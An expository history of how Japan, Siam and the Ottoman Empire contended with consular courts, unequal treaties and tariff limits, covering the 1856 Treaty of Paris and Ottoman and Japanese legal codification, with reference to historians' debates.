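# How Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire Sought Admission to European International Society

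## What were Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire excluded from?

In the nineteenth century the governments of Europe treated one another as legal equals. They exchanged ambassadors, signed treaties that bound both sides alike, and left each state to run its own courts and set its own taxes. Historians use the term international society for a group of states that regard common rules and institutions as binding in their dealings with one another. Lawyers of the time spoke of the family of nations, meaning the states they counted as full members under international law. The family began as Christian Europe and later took in the United States and the republics of Latin America. Most of Asia and Africa lay outside it, and by 1914 European powers had colonized much of that territory.

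The Ottoman Empire, Japan and Siam (now Thailand) escaped colonization and kept their own rulers and armies. But each had accepted agreements under which foreigners on its soil answered to foreign judges and it could not raise customs duties without foreign consent. Historians call such agreements unequal treaties because one side received privileges that the other did not get in return. Japan needed about half a century to end them, and Siam about eighty years.

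The reasons Europeans gave for excluding these states changed over time. In *A Diplomatic History of Thailand* (2022, first published in 1943), the Thai prince and diplomat Wan Waithayakon writes that Europe's rulers accepted one another as independent and therefore equal, and because they were all Christian, the rule held among Christian countries. By the nineteenth century, lawyers talked more of civilization than of Christianity. Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism*, a study of foreign courts in Japan, the Ottoman Empire and China, adds a doctrine from legal theory. Followers of the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin defined law as the commands of a sovereign, backed by force. Kayaoglu argues that British jurists and officials refined this idea of sovereignty in their dealings with Asia, partly to exclude Asian states from it.

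No treaty listed what a state had to do to qualify. Historians have pieced the test together from what lawyers wrote and diplomats demanded, and they call it the standard of civilization. It usually required a government to keep order throughout its territory and protect the lives, property and trade of foreigners there. The government needed written laws that a European could look up, and judges who applied them without torture or bribes. It had to keep permanent embassies abroad, honour its treaties and fight its wars by the accepted rules. Many writers also expected it to give up customs that offended Europeans, such as slavery and polygamy. Nobody had agreed on a final list, so the Europeans who applied it could always add to it. *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law* (Shahabuddin, 2019) describes Japan after the 1850s as "semi-civilized" under this standard, a middle grade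 whose members could sign treaties but could not expect equal ones.

Kayaoglu thinks superior strength alone cannot explain where Europeans set up their own courts. They never did so in Latin America, although its states were often weak and foreign merchants there made much the same complaints about local justice as merchants in Asia. The closest they came was a short-lived joint commission for British and French claims in Uruguay in 1857. Belgium and Greece had the right to their own courts in the Ottoman Empire, though neither was strong enough to force such terms on another state. This is good evidence that the category a state fell into mattered as well as its power, but not that category mattered more, since a small European state could rely on terms that larger ones had won.

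### How a consular court worked

Suppose that in 1860 a British merchant in Bangkok buys rice on credit from a Siamese trader and does not pay. The trader cannot sue him before a Siamese judge. He has to take his claim to the British consul, an official of the merchant's own government, who decides it under English law. Lawyers call this exemption of foreigners from the courts and laws of the country they live in extraterritoriality, and they call the consul's court a consular court. If the trader loses, he has to appeal abroad, and the final court for the whole British system was the Privy Council in London. Wan Waithayakon recounts that when a Siamese sued a Frenchman, the appeal went at first to Pondicherry in French India and in later years to Saigon.

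If instead the trader owed the merchant, the merchant sued him before Siamese judges, under Siamese law. Cases went to the court of the defendant's own government. Each government could send an official to watch the other's hearings and could ask for a copy of the record.

Siam at first agreed only to share jurisdiction with the British consul. Under Article II of the treaty that Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, signed in Bangkok in April 1855, the consul was to decide mixed disputes "in conjunction with the proper Siamese officers" ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty of Friendship and Commerce Between Great Britain and Siam*). The British government's legal adviser objected that this gave the consul no exclusive power over British subjects. So when Bowring's secretary, Harry Parkes, brought the ratified treaty back to Bangkok in 1856, he negotiated a supplementary agreement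 that removed the joint hearings little more than a year after the treaty was signed. Parkes had no written authority to ask for the change. King Mongkut noticed this but let him negotiate anyway for the sake of good relations with Britain. This account of the change comes from Snidvongs's *Siam's Foreign Relations in the Reign of King Mongkut, 1851-1868*, a 1960 London doctoral thesis that draws on Siamese, British and French archives.

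The trader still had one form of leverage, because the Siamese negotiators had insisted on a right to object when a British subject wanted to leave the country. An unpaid debt would presumably have been sufficient grounds.

The same trader would have followed a different procedure in Yokohama, the port that grew up beside Kanagawa after Japan opened it to trade in 1859. Under the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship, and Commerce* that Lord Elgin signed for Britain in August 1858, a Japanese with a grievance against a British subject took it to the consul, who had to try for a friendly settlement. If that failed, the consul asked the Japanese authorities to examine the case with him. The British authorities promised to do their utmost to recover debts, though neither government would pay them. The American treaty, negotiated by the consul-general Townsend Harris and signed a month earlier, was simpler.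 The text in "The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, opened American consular courts to Japanese creditors and Japanese courts to American ones. As British practice grew more formal, appeals from the consular courts in Japan went to a British Supreme Court in Shanghai and from there to London, so even a small claim could take a long time to settle.

On paper these rules were symmetrical within Siam and Japan, since a Siamese or Japanese defendant also kept his own judges. But a Siamese who ran up debts in London faced an English court like anyone else, with no consul of his own to try him. Snidvongs doubts that this grievance mattered much in practice, because she found no evidence that Western authorities treated Siamese subjects harshly, and the Siamese government never seriously sought an exemption for them. She takes the loss of authority at home far more seriously.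 When two foreigners of different nationality quarrelled in Bangkok, their consuls settled the dispute, and if the consuls could not agree, they wrote to their own governments without involving the Siamese.

Criminal cases caused the sharpest disputes. In July 1905 a bomb meant for the Ottoman sultan killed twenty-six people in Constantinople. Charles Edouard Joris, a Belgian, confessed to preparing and planting it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium replied that only a Belgian consul could try a Belgian. The Ottoman government resisted for a time, then released him.

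Foreign consuls could also extend their authority to people who would not ordinarily be considered foreigners. In Siam, French officials registered Chinese employees and migrants from Indochina as French subjects, which placed them outside the jurisdiction of Siamese courts. Wan Waithayakon puts the number registered at 200 in 1893 and 30,000 in 1896. He was a patriot writing in wartime, with many complaints against France, so the second figure deserves some caution. But the incentive he describes was real, because each person registered gave the consul another reason to intervene.

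### The founding treaties

The Ottoman arrangements were by far the oldest. Europeans called them capitulations, from the Latin *capitula*, the chapters into which the texts were divided. Sultans granted them from a position of strength, to make trade easier for foreign merchants. Histories often begin with a French agreement of 1535, which let the French consul judge French subjects by French law, but many historians doubt that the sultan ever ratified it and prefer to start from a grant of 1569. Wan Waithayakon explains the practice by noting that Christian merchants insisted on their own laws, while Ottoman law was based on the Koran and applied to Muslims. Over the next three centuries, the balance of power shifted towards Europe, and European governments came to treat the sultan's favour as a binding right. An Anglo-Ottoman convention of 1838 limited total duties on British imports to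 5 percent.

Siam had met the idea before 1855 too. An agreement of 1687 allowed the French trading company's local chief to judge its employees, and a Siamese judge sat with a French representative when one of them fell out with an outsider. King Petraja drove the French out soon afterwards. Treaties of 1826 with Britain and 1833 with the United States then left foreigners under Siamese law. The Bowring Treaty reversed that. Its main terms, apart from the consul's court, concerned money and movement:

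- Imports paid 3 percent of their market value. Opium came in free of duty, but the importer could sell it only to the holder of the state's opium monopoly.
- Each export paid a single tax at a rate listed in a schedule, however many inland tolls Siam had charged on it before.
- British subjects could trade in every Siamese port and deal directly with producers, which broke the royal and noble trading monopolies.
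- They could rent land in Bangkok, and own it within twenty-four hours' journey of the city, subject to some limits near the walls.

Bowring got all this in under two weeks of bargaining. The Siamese objected strongly to the consular court because they expected other nations to demand the same, but they won only a condition that no consul should arrive until ten British ships had called. When the commissioners went back on points they had already accepted, Bowring threatened to keep his warship, the *Rattler*, anchored in the river in front of his lodgings, and to go away and consult the British admiral. The commissioners gave in. As they had expected, other nations followed, and by 1870 Siam had signed eleven more treaties on the same pattern.

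Five years after an American naval squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan, the Tokugawa shogun, the military ruler whom the English texts call the Tycoon, agreed to treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France, all within a few months of 1858. The treaties opened a handful of ports to foreign residents, gave consuls power to try their own nationals, and tied customs duties to an annexed tariff. The editors' note to *The Treaty of Amity and Commerce Between the United States and Japan* explains that the tariff was 5 percent on machinery, shipping materials and raw materials such as lead, tin and zinc. Most other goods paid 20 percent. Popular accounts tend to give 5 percent for the whole tariff, but nearly everything came down to about that rate only with a convention of 1866. Japan kept opium out, which Siam had not managed to do.

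Most-favoured-nation clauses linked these separate treaties. Under such a clause, a state promises one country any privilege it grants to another. Britain had one in both its Siamese treaty (Article X) and its Japanese treaty (Article XXIII). Harris's treaty has a narrower version that covers only duties, but the Americans already had the broad one from Perry's convention of 1854. Siam and Japan gave this promise but did not receive it in return. Parkes relied on the clause in 1855, when he told the Foreign Office that several gaps in Bowring's text did not matter, because the Americans had secured those points in 1833 and British subjects could claim them too.

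The clause made it hard for a government to regain its powers. If one country agreed to pay Siam a higher duty, its merchants would lose ground to every rival still paying 3 percent, so no country wanted to go first. Even internal taxes could need the consent of every treaty power, since a foreigner who refused to pay would be brought before his own consul. According to Wan Waithayakon, one tax bill circulated among the legations for fourteen years before Siam could enact it. The treaties allowed for revision, after ten years in Siam's case and from July 1872 in Japan's, but either side could only ask for talks. Neither could end a treaty alone, and no treaty had an expiry date.

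### Three things that recognition could mean

When Parkes returned to Bangkok in 1856, he also carried a letter from Queen Victoria that addressed Siam as a sister kingdom. Mongkut was delighted, which Parkes put down to vanity. Snidvongs reads his response as policy, arguing that Mongkut believed Europeans kept one set of manners for each other and another for peoples they thought uncivilized, and that Siam's safety depended on getting into the first group. Having gained this kind of recognition, Mongkut gave up another within weeks by accepting the agreement that took his officers off the bench in British cases.

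A state could be excluded from legal membership, equal terms or rank. *Legal membership* means that international law covers a state, and that others accept its envoys, invite it to conferences and acknowledge that the rules protect it. *Equal terms* means freedom from unequal treaties, so that the state judges foreigners in its own courts and sets its own import duties (tariff autonomy). *Rank* means treatment as a great power, one of the few whose agreement the others needed. In Europe, the great powers had settled major questions together since 1815, a practice called the Concert of Europe.

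A state could have one of the three without the others. In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, the powers admitted the Ottoman Empire to the public law of Europe, the treaties and customs that governed their relations, but they kept their consular courts in its cities. Siam took part in the Hague peace conference of 1899, which Wan Waithayakon counts as its formal entry into the family of nations, while foreign consuls were still trying cases in Bangkok. In 1898, a year before the foreign courts in Japan closed, Japan even obtained consular jurisdiction over its own subjects in Siam, to last until Siam had finished its law codes. The later sections therefore specify which of the three each route brought, and use "recognition" only where the difference does not matter.

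### When the limits ended

Equal terms are the easiest of the three to date, though sources differ on Siam. Kayaoglu dates the end of British jurisdiction there to 1937. Wan Waithayakon dates it to 1909, when Britain agreed to move its subjects into Siamese courts, at first into special ones where foreign consular officers played a part. He also gives 1940, a date that comes from the treaties of the 1920s. Under those treaties, the other powers accepted Siamese courts but kept a right to take over cases against their nationals until five years after Siam had put its codes into force. Siam completed the codes in 1935. But new treaties in 1937 and 1938 restored full jurisdiction before the five years were up, so they are the better date for the end of the system as a whole.

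The year in the first column is when the main treaty took effect for Japan and when the powers signed it for Turkey. The tariff limits outlasted the courts in both countries. In Siam, tariff ceilings on cotton, iron and machinery lasted until 1936, and a few smaller restrictions until the treaties of 1937 and 1938.

| State | End of consular jurisdiction | End of treaty limits on tariffs |
|---|---|---|
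| Japan | 1899 | 1911 |
| Ottoman Empire / Turkey | 1923 (in force 1924) | 1929 |
| Siam / Thailand | 1937–38 (British subjects moved to Siamese courts from 1909) | 1937–38 (partial freedom from the 1920s) |

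## What did the Ottoman Empire gain from the Treaty of Paris in 1856?

The Ottoman Empire gained admission to the public law of Europe through Article VII of the Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War. Lawyers still disagree about whether the article changed the empire's legal position, raised its rank or did neither.

### How the Porte reached the congress

Forty years earlier the Porte had chosen to take no part in the Vienna peace settlement of 1814–15, from which the Concert of Europe grew. Smiley and Genell (2022), in *Ottoman Empire*, a draft chapter for a history of international law, connect this choice with a power struggle in Constantinople. The winning faction thought European politics was full of intrigue and could only bring the empire further losses. But staying out did not protect the empire. In 1827, during the Greek revolt, British, French and Russian ships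 destroyed the Ottoman fleet at Navarino, although none of the three governments had declared war. Greece became independent, and Serbia, Moldavia and Wallachia received autonomous governments on terms that the powers imposed. Smiley and Genell argue that Ottoman diplomats concluded from these defeats that treaties might protect territory the army could no longer hold.

The Porte had a chance to apply that lesson in 1853, when Russia claimed a right to protect the sultan's Orthodox Christian subjects and sent troops into Moldavia and Wallachia, which owed the sultan tribute. The Porte declared war in October. The empire's highest religious authority approved a holy war, but the published declaration gave secular reasons. It accused Russia of interfering with privileges the sultan had granted to the Greek Orthodox Church and of occupying his territory in breach of treaties.

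Britain and France joined the war on the Ottoman side in 1854, and Sardinia in 1855. The alliance convention of April 1854 openly put the balance of power in Europe first, and Britain and France renounced any gains for themselves. In August Britain, France and Austria drew up peace terms known as the Four Points. According to *Paris, Congress and Treaty of 1856*, these included a guarantee of Ottoman sovereignty and territory, and replaced Russia's claim to protect Ottoman Christians with protection by Europe in general. Russia, with its treasury empty, accepted the coalition's terms in January 1856. Articles VII and IX of the treaty go back to these terms.

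Article VII had a precursor in a clause drafted at the failed peace talks in Vienna in 1855, which would have let the Porte share in the advantages of the concert that public law had established among European states. At Paris, the grand vizier, Ali Pasha, represented the Porte on the committee that prepared the articles, alongside the second delegates of the other powers. Ottoman diplomats had never before helped to draft a general European peace. A lithograph of the congress in Baumgart's study *Der Friede von Paris 1856* (1972) shows Ali Pasha sitting at the table next to the French chairman while the Russian delegates stand.

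### What Article VII promised

In the article, Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia declare that the Porte may "participate in the advantages" of Europe's public law and of its Concert. They do not say that the Ottoman Empire has become a member of anything, and the wording leaves open whether the Porte would help settle questions as one of the powers in the Concert or only benefit from what they settled.

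The delegates drew up the treaty only in French, so the translations had no authority, but they show how differently people could read it. The English version used "System" and put "Concert" in brackets. *Avrupa Uygarlık Eşiğinde Bâbıâli* (Ünyılmaz, 2019) reprints the Ottoman text, which used *cemiyet*, a word for a society or association, and described the Porte as a shareholder in its benefits. An official in Constantinople could reasonably have understood this as membership.

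The next words are firmer, with each of the six promising to respect the empire's independence and territorial integrity. All six then guaranteed "in common" that everyone would keep this promise, and agreed to treat any breach as "a question of general interest". The article gives no procedure for enforcing the guarantee and contains no mention of sending troops. Russia was also one of the guarantors, so if the guarantee required all six to act together, it would fail in the case of a Russian attack, when the Porte most needed it.

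Article VIII required the Porte and any signatory in a dispute with it to let the remaining signatories try to mediate before either side used force. The Spectator reported in May 1856 that the British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, had persuaded the congress to recommend this to all states, but only as a wish and as far as circumstances allowed.

The other articles gave the Porte some of the usual roles of a European power, such as a seat on the international commission that was to clear the mouths of the Danube. On 16 April its delegates signed a declaration on war at sea, which abolished privateering (the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade) and protected neutral goods. The Ottoman government thus helped to write general rules of international law, which the signatories then invited other states to accept.

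But the treaty also limited the sultan's control over his own territory. It closed the Black Sea to all warships except six small steamers and four lighter vessels each for Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and it barred both states from keeping naval arsenals on its shores. Although the sultan was on the winning side, he accepted the same restrictions as Russia, but he could still station a fleet nearby in the Straits. Moldavia, Wallachia and Serbia stayed under his overlordship but came under the powers' collective guarantee. If disorder broke out in Moldavia or Wallachia, he had to consult the other signatories, and nobody could send troops there without their prior agreement.

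### Article IX and the sultan's edict

On 18 February 1856, a week before the congress opened, Sultan Abdülmecid issued a reform edict (the *Islahat Fermanı*) that promised non-Muslims equal treatment in taxation, schools, public office and the courts. Ottoman ministers had worked on the text with the British, French and Austrian ambassadors. The timing mattered because the Four Points had already made the treatment of Ottoman Christians an issue for the peace talks. If the sultan announced equality himself, the powers would have less reason to impose it on him by treaty.

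Article IX describes the edict as "emanating spontaneously" from the sultan's sovereign will. It says that he has resolved to communicate the edict to the powers and that they recognise the high value of this communication. But the communication cannot "in any case" give them a right to interfere, together or separately, in the sultan's relations with his subjects or in the administration of his empire.

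Read literally, this bans intervention without exception. The Ottoman negotiators nevertheless opposed the language about improving the condition of Christians. Smiley and Genell think they were right to worry, and argue that Article IX immediately undercut Article VII by making non-intervention depend on reform. Eliana Augusti goes further in *What Kind of End for the Ottoman Empire?* She sees the article as a device for intervention because, once the edict was in a treaty, the powers could treat its neglect as an offence and punish it.

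The wording counts against both readings, since the article sets no condition and names no penalty. The case for them rests on how the powers behaved afterwards and what they thought of non-intervention in general. According to the Spectator's summary of the protocols, Clarendon told the congress on 8 April that no government has a right to interfere in another's internal affairs, but that in some cases the exception becomes "equally a right and a duty". He was talking about the misgovernment of Naples, a Christian kingdom whose place in Europe nobody doubted. So the Ottomans were not alone in facing this kind of argument, though it was easier to apply to them.

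The treaty was tested in 1860, after massacres of Christians in Mount Lebanon and Damascus. France wanted to send troops, and the powers first sought the Porte's agreement. The protocol of 3 August 1860, as printed in The Gazette, opens with the sultan's wish to stop the bloodshed, and the Ottoman envoy Ahmed Vefik signed it with the representatives of five powers. A mostly French force then landed in Syria. The following year Mount Lebanon became an autonomous district under a Christian governor, whom the Porte appointed in agreement with the powers. The expedition did not break Article IX because the sultan had consented to it, though France was eager to send troops in any case.

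### The capitulations at the congress

Ali Pasha repeatedly told the congress that the capitulations, which let foreign consuls judge disputes in Ottoman cities, conflicted with the empire's new status under the public law of Europe. Some delegates accepted the point in principle. Baron Bourqueney of France agreed that the privileges restricted the Porte's authority more than was desirable, but he wanted any change to keep pace with Ottoman reforms. The congress recorded a wish that the powers and the Porte should discuss the question in Constantinople after the peace.

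The powers never seriously returned to the question of the capitulations, although Smiley and Genell note that the Ottoman foreign ministry kept asking them to. The treaty itself helped keep the capitulations in place. Article XXXII restored the pre-war trade rules between the former enemies until new agreements replaced them, and promised their subjects most-favoured-nation treatment in all other matters. In effect, this gave Russians in Ottoman ports the same consular protection as British and French subjects.

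Bourqueney's answer, that the powers would give up their courts when Ottoman justice satisfied them, became the usual one. In response, the Porte worked for years to introduce new legal codes and courts, but this did not end the capitulations either.

### Did the treaty make Turkey a subject of international law?

Many lawyers of the later nineteenth century thought the treaty had admitted the Ottoman Empire to European international law. The German jurist August Wilhelm Heffter wrote in 1855 that European states applied international law to the empire only on the basis of politics and reciprocity. By the 1866 edition of his book, he counted it among the states of European public law. Ünyılmaz lists several others who took this view, including the Swiss jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli and Lassa Oppenheim. Oppenheim's 1905 textbook taught that international law stopped being limited to Christian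 states when the Ottoman Empire was admitted.

This account is hard to reconcile with the centuries before 1856, when European governments exchanged envoys with the Porte and signed dozens of treaties with it. A. H. Smith, an English lawyer writing in 1932, concluded that the general body of international law had applied to Turkey all along and that the supposed recognition of 1856 made no practical difference. He read the article as admitting the empire to a narrower European group, which the Vienna settlement had formed in 1815.

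Good evidence supports Smith's claim about the earlier period. In the Austro-Ottoman peace of 1791, each side promised the other's ministers the privileges of the *droit des gens*, the law of nations. But British judges did not think the law applied in full. Sir William Scott, who decided prize cases in the Admiralty court in the early 1800s, said that the inhabitants of the Ottoman Empire did not have "exactly the same Law of Nations with ourselves", and that his court would not hold them to the law's utmost rigour.

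Hugh McKinnon Wood compared the two theories with the records of the negotiations in *The Treaty of Paris and Turkey's Status in International Law* (1943) and found little sign that people in 1856 thought they were creating a new legal person. British parliamentarians who welcomed the treaty spoke loosely of Turkey's entry into "the pale of European States", the "common law of Europe" and the "European system". A German history of the Eastern question published in 1858 discussed the article together with the guarantee of Ottoman territory, and mentioned no fundamental change in Turkey's relation to international law.

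According to Ünyılmaz, Wood concluded that the article gave the empire the benefits of the Concert by treaty, to preserve the balance of power, and did not recognise Turkey as a new subject of international law. Wood's view is closer to Smith's than to Oppenheim's, though Smith thought the Porte joined the European group, while Wood thought it mainly enjoyed the group's protection. The Vienna draft of 1855 supports Wood, because it described a concert that public law had established and did not offer admission to public law separately. Gerrit Gong, who wrote the main modern study of the standard of civilization (1984), also treats the admission as a temporary measure against Russia, since the standard took shape only later in the century.

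More recent historians have debated what the empire gained from the article. Berdal Aral calls the Ottoman Empire the first non-Christian state in the Concert, but does not see its entry as abrupt after centuries of war, trade and diplomacy with Europe. He adds that the empire gained great prestige among other Muslims. Cemil Aydin argues that the treaty forced European governments to commit to the idea that an empire under a Muslim dynasty could belong to their system. In return, he writes, the Ottomans accepted British, French, Dutch and Russian rule over Muslim populations, and did not support the Indian revolt against Britain in 1857.

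Augusti, who sets out both arguments, thinks the Ottomans deceived themselves. She calls the admission meaningless and points out that the consular courts stayed open. Some European lawyers had never accepted the empire. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer, a founder of the Institute of International Law, called the admission a mistake and proposed that Europeans take Constantinople.

Augusti is right that the Porte gained nothing on equal terms from the congress. But "meaningless" is too strong for its legal membership, because the Porte helped to make the maritime declaration and could demand mediation under a treaty, even if it had held much of its legal standing before 1856. Its rank is harder to judge, because it took part in the congress but the largest question there was its own future.

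### What became of the guarantee

Britain, France and Austria evidently shared the doubt about a guarantee that included Russia. On 15 April 1856, two weeks after the main treaty, they signed another guaranteeing Ottoman independence and integrity "jointly and severally", so that each was bound even if the others failed to act. They also agreed to regard any breach of the Treaty of Paris as a cause of war. On paper, this was the strongest protection that European powers ever gave the empire.

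In October 1870, while France was losing a war against Prussia, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the Black Sea clauses. The powers met in London, declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent, and then gave Russia that consent in March 1871. The Porte signed as a full party and recovered its own right to a Black Sea fleet, but no power had gone to war over a breach that the April treaty classed as a cause of war.

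The larger failure began with a revolt in Herzegovina in 1875. The powers demanded autonomy for Bosnia, Herzegovina and Bulgaria, and Ottoman diplomats cited the Treaty of Paris in refusing, saying that the proposals "annihilated the authority of the sovereign". In December 1876 the sultan issued a constitution whose first article stated that the provinces that already had autonomy were an integral part of the empire. Russia declared war in April 1877 on the ground that the Porte would not carry out reforms for Balkan Christians. The Porte protested that Russia was violating the principle of non-intervention, but none of the three guarantors of April 1856 fought for the empire. Austria-Hungary had secretly promised Russia neutrality in return for Bosnia and Herzegovina. France was still recovering from its defeat by Prussia, and British opinion had turned against the Ottomans after their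 irregular troops massacred Bulgarian villagers.

Russia won, and the powers revised its peace terms at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. Serbia, Montenegro and Romania became independent. Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Britain took over Cyprus under a separate agreement in which it promised to defend the sultan's Asian lands. The Berlin treaty confirmed the parts of the Treaty of Paris that it did not change, so Article VII formally remained in force. But it weakened Article IX by requiring the Porte to report on reforms in its Armenian provinces, which the powers were to supervise.

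In *The European Concert in the Eastern Question* (1885), the Oxford lawyer T. E. Holland argued that the two congresses had both treated the fate of the empire as a common concern of the European powers, which Russia could not settle alone. The later history of Article VII fits this view. The powers upheld its clause about a "question of general interest" far better than its promise of territorial integrity, and they used their common interest to decide which territory the sultan would lose.

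The European powers seldom took that territory from the sultan outright. Smiley and Aimee Genell, who has studied the empire's autonomous provinces, argue that European governments presented autonomy as an old Ottoman practice, although the form they imposed was new. The Berlin treaty put Bulgaria under the sultan's "suzerainty", a loose overlordship, and neighbouring Eastern Rumelia under his "sovereignty", although both were autonomous. Bosnia and Cyprus remained Ottoman in law while Austrian and British officials governed them. These arrangements let the powers say they had respected the empire's integrity and let the Ottoman government keep claiming the land.

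The Porte responded to these losses by making more use of legal argument. After 1878 the foreign ministry set up an Office of Legal Counsel, whose two permanent advisers wrote scores of opinions defending the sultan's rights. The Treaty of Paris remained the main text the office relied on in territorial disputes until the First World War.

The Treaty of Paris did not stop France and Britain from taking control of Tunis and Egypt. In May 1881 a French army forced the ruler of Tunis, whom the Porte considered its vassal, to sign a treaty that made his country a French protectorate. The Porte protested, but the other powers did nothing. In June 1882 six powers, including Britain, met outside Constantinople to discuss a nationalist movement in Egypt and promised one another not to seek territory or exclusive privileges there. Within three weeks British warships had bombarded Alexandria, and by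 September a British army controlled the country. Britain continued to acknowledge the sultan as Egypt's overlord, but its troops were still there when Britain and the Ottoman Empire went to war in 1914.

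## How did Japan and the Ottoman Empire use new legal codes to bid for treaty revision?

In 1872 Western governments told Japan much the same thing that Baron Bourqueney had told the Ottoman government at Paris, that foreign courts could close only as local justice improved. Both states turned to codification, the writing of a country's law into systematic codes, usually on French or German models. They hoped that foreigners would then accept their courts and agree to treaty revision, the replacement of unequal treaties with equal ones. Each government also needed one law for the whole country in order to tax, conscript and police it. The Ottomans started about thirty years before the Japanese and had a French-style penal code before Yokohama opened to trade. But Japan closed the foreign courts on its soil in 1899, while consuls judged cases in Constantinople until the First World War.

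### What the Ottomans borrowed and what they kept

The Ottoman reform period known as the Tanzimat began on 3 November 1839, when the foreign minister, Mustafa Reşid Pasha, read out an edict to ministers, religious scholars and foreign diplomats in the Gülhane park beside the sultan's palace. The empire had just lost an army to its own governor of Egypt and needed European help. In the edict the young sultan, Abdülmecid, blamed a century and a half of decline on neglect of Islamic law. He promised new laws to protect the life, honour and property of all his subjects, whatever their religion, and said that nobody would be put to death without a public trial. He also ordered copies sent to the embassies of friendly powers so that they could witness the promise. Historians disagree about whether he was mainly addressing Europe or his own officials, who also had reason to fear sudden execution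 and confiscation.

A short penal code followed in 1840. It was still Islamic in its terms, but it made even a minister liable to death for killing a shepherd. Commercial law was harder to reform because merchants lent at interest, which Islamic jurists forbade. Reşid lost his office in 1841 after religious scholars attacked his draft of a commercial code. After he returned to power, the commercial code of 1850 closely followed the French code of 1807, including its provisions on interest. The penal code of 1858 adapted the French code of 1810, but its first article preserved the rights that Islamic law gave to individuals, so a murdered man's family could still go to a religious court and claim either blood money or the killer's death.

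From 1864 the Ottoman government set up new state courts, the *nizamiye* courts, across the provinces. Muslim and non-Muslim judges sat together, often under a president who also served as a religious judge. The religious courts kept jurisdiction over marriage, divorce and inheritance. Laws of 1879 gave the state courts public prosecutors and French-style procedure.

These courts still needed a civil code for ordinary sales, leases and debts. Ali Pasha, who had represented the Porte at Paris, favoured translating the French one. The jurist and historian Ahmed Cevdet Pasha argued for a code drawn from Islamic law, and he won. Between 1869 and 1876 his commission published the Mecelle, sixteen books with 1,851 articles. It put the rulings of the Hanafi school, the Ottomans' official school of Islamic law, into numbered articles like those of a European code. It opened with about a hundred general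 maxims, such as the rule that doubt does not displace certainty. The Mecelle met one common European complaint, since a foreign lawyer could now look up the Ottoman law of sale in a book, but its content was Islamic law.

### Why foreigners' cases stayed with the consuls

From the 1840s the Porte brought some foreigners into its own legal system through mixed commercial courts, where two assessors from the foreign merchant's own community sat as judges with the Ottoman members. But the consulate's interpreter, the dragoman, had to attend, and if he refused to sign a judgment, the Ottoman authorities could rarely carry it out. A dispute between two Frenchmen still went to the French consul.

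European diplomats also objected that religious courts would not accept a Christian's evidence against a Muslim. The state courts did accept it, but diplomats doubted that judges who worked in both systems would behave very differently in one than in the other.

The treaties themselves were an obstacle that no legal code could remove. Todd (2018) argues in *Beneath Sovereignty*, a study of foreign jurisdiction in Egypt, that the Anglo-Ottoman convention of 1838 mattered more for law than for customs duties. A treaty of 1809 had merely restored the capitulations as the sultan had issued them, but in 1838 he confirmed British privileges "now and for ever". France obtained similar wording two months later. After that, the Ottomans could not argue that the sultan was free to take back what he had granted, and they had no date on which to reopen the question.

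In one case the Porte gained some jurisdiction over foreigners in exchange for letting them own land. The law of 1867 that allowed this applied only to subjects of governments that signed a protocol, and France was the first to sign, in 1868. Foreign landowners then had to go to Ottoman courts in disputes over their land. In places nine hours or more from the nearest consul, local courts could also hear small claims against foreigners without a consular delegate present. These gains were minor, and foreigners could now own land as well as trade in the empire.

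A consul could challenge a local court even when it applied law like his own country's, as a dispute over a Cairo beerhouse shows. Joseph Escoffier, a Frenchman, rented the beerhouse in the Azbakeya gardens, and he and then his widow Delphine refused for two years to pay the rent of 3,250 francs a quarter. Egypt was an autonomous Ottoman province whose commercial courts applied law modelled on that of France. On 2 September 1873 a dozen police officers enforced one court's decision by sealing the premises, which Delphine Escoffier called an "act of savagery". The next day the French consul put his own seals on the building to assert France's jurisdiction, and his superior sent the case to the foreign ministry in Paris. The ministry's lawyers found that the court's procedure and reasoning conformed to French commercial law, and dismissed the complaint. Joseph Escoffier had also waived his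 right to a consular court in the lease. The Egyptian court had in effect applied French law correctly to a French debtor, but the dispute was settled only when Paris ruled on it.

### The Iwakura mission and Japan's first codes

Unlike the capitulations, Japan's treaties had a date for revision, July 1872, and a party that wanted it had to give a year's notice. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, wanted revision from the beginning. In 1869 the court noble Iwakura Tomomi called it the country's "greatest shame" that there were foreign troops in its ports and that foreign officials punished their own countrymen for breaking Japanese law. In December 1871 he took about a hundred politicians, officials, scholars and students abroad to study Western countries and sound out their governments about revision.

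The envoys had not planned to negotiate in Washington, but they began talks because the Americans seemed willing. In *Japans „Ungleiche Verträge“*, Bälz and Dröll quote the reply of the American secretary of state, Hamilton Fish, that Japan had to adopt and enforce a legal system "in harmony with that of the Christian Powers". Two of the envoys, Ōkubo Toshimichi and Itō Hirobumi, sailed back to Tokyo to get authority to sign a new treaty. There the German diplomat Max von Brandt told the government that the most-favoured-nation clauses would spoil such a deal. Jaluzot explains in *Les traités inégaux japonais, de leur signature à leur renégociation* that Britain held it could claim privileges Japan granted another power without giving anything in return. Iwakura dropped the talks. In London the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, told him that Britain gave up jurisdiction over its subjects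 in proportion to a country's progress in civilization.

Neither Fish nor Granville said which laws would be enough, so Japan was free to choose its models. But the envoys had already brought a new criminal code based on Chinese law, which reflected badly on them in countries where people saw China as the home of despotism.

Foreigners had reason to fear Japanese criminal law. Under the shoguns, the rules had been instructions to officials that ordinary people never saw, and punishments included flogging, burning and crucifixion. A conviction for a serious crime normally required a confession, and officials could use torture to get one. In 1874 the scholar Tsuda Mamichi wrote that unless Japan abolished torture, it could not sign equal treaties or try its European residents. The government abolished it in 1879. A penal code on the French model, drafted by the French jurist Gustave Boissonade,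 came into force in 1882. It allowed no punishment without a law and limited penalties to hanging, fines and various kinds of confinement. Bälz and Dröll cite the criminal lawyer Yamanaka, who doubts that most Japanese knew what was in the code and calls it a "façade of modernization". Judges without Western training struggled to apply it. Still, the code did end cruel punishments.

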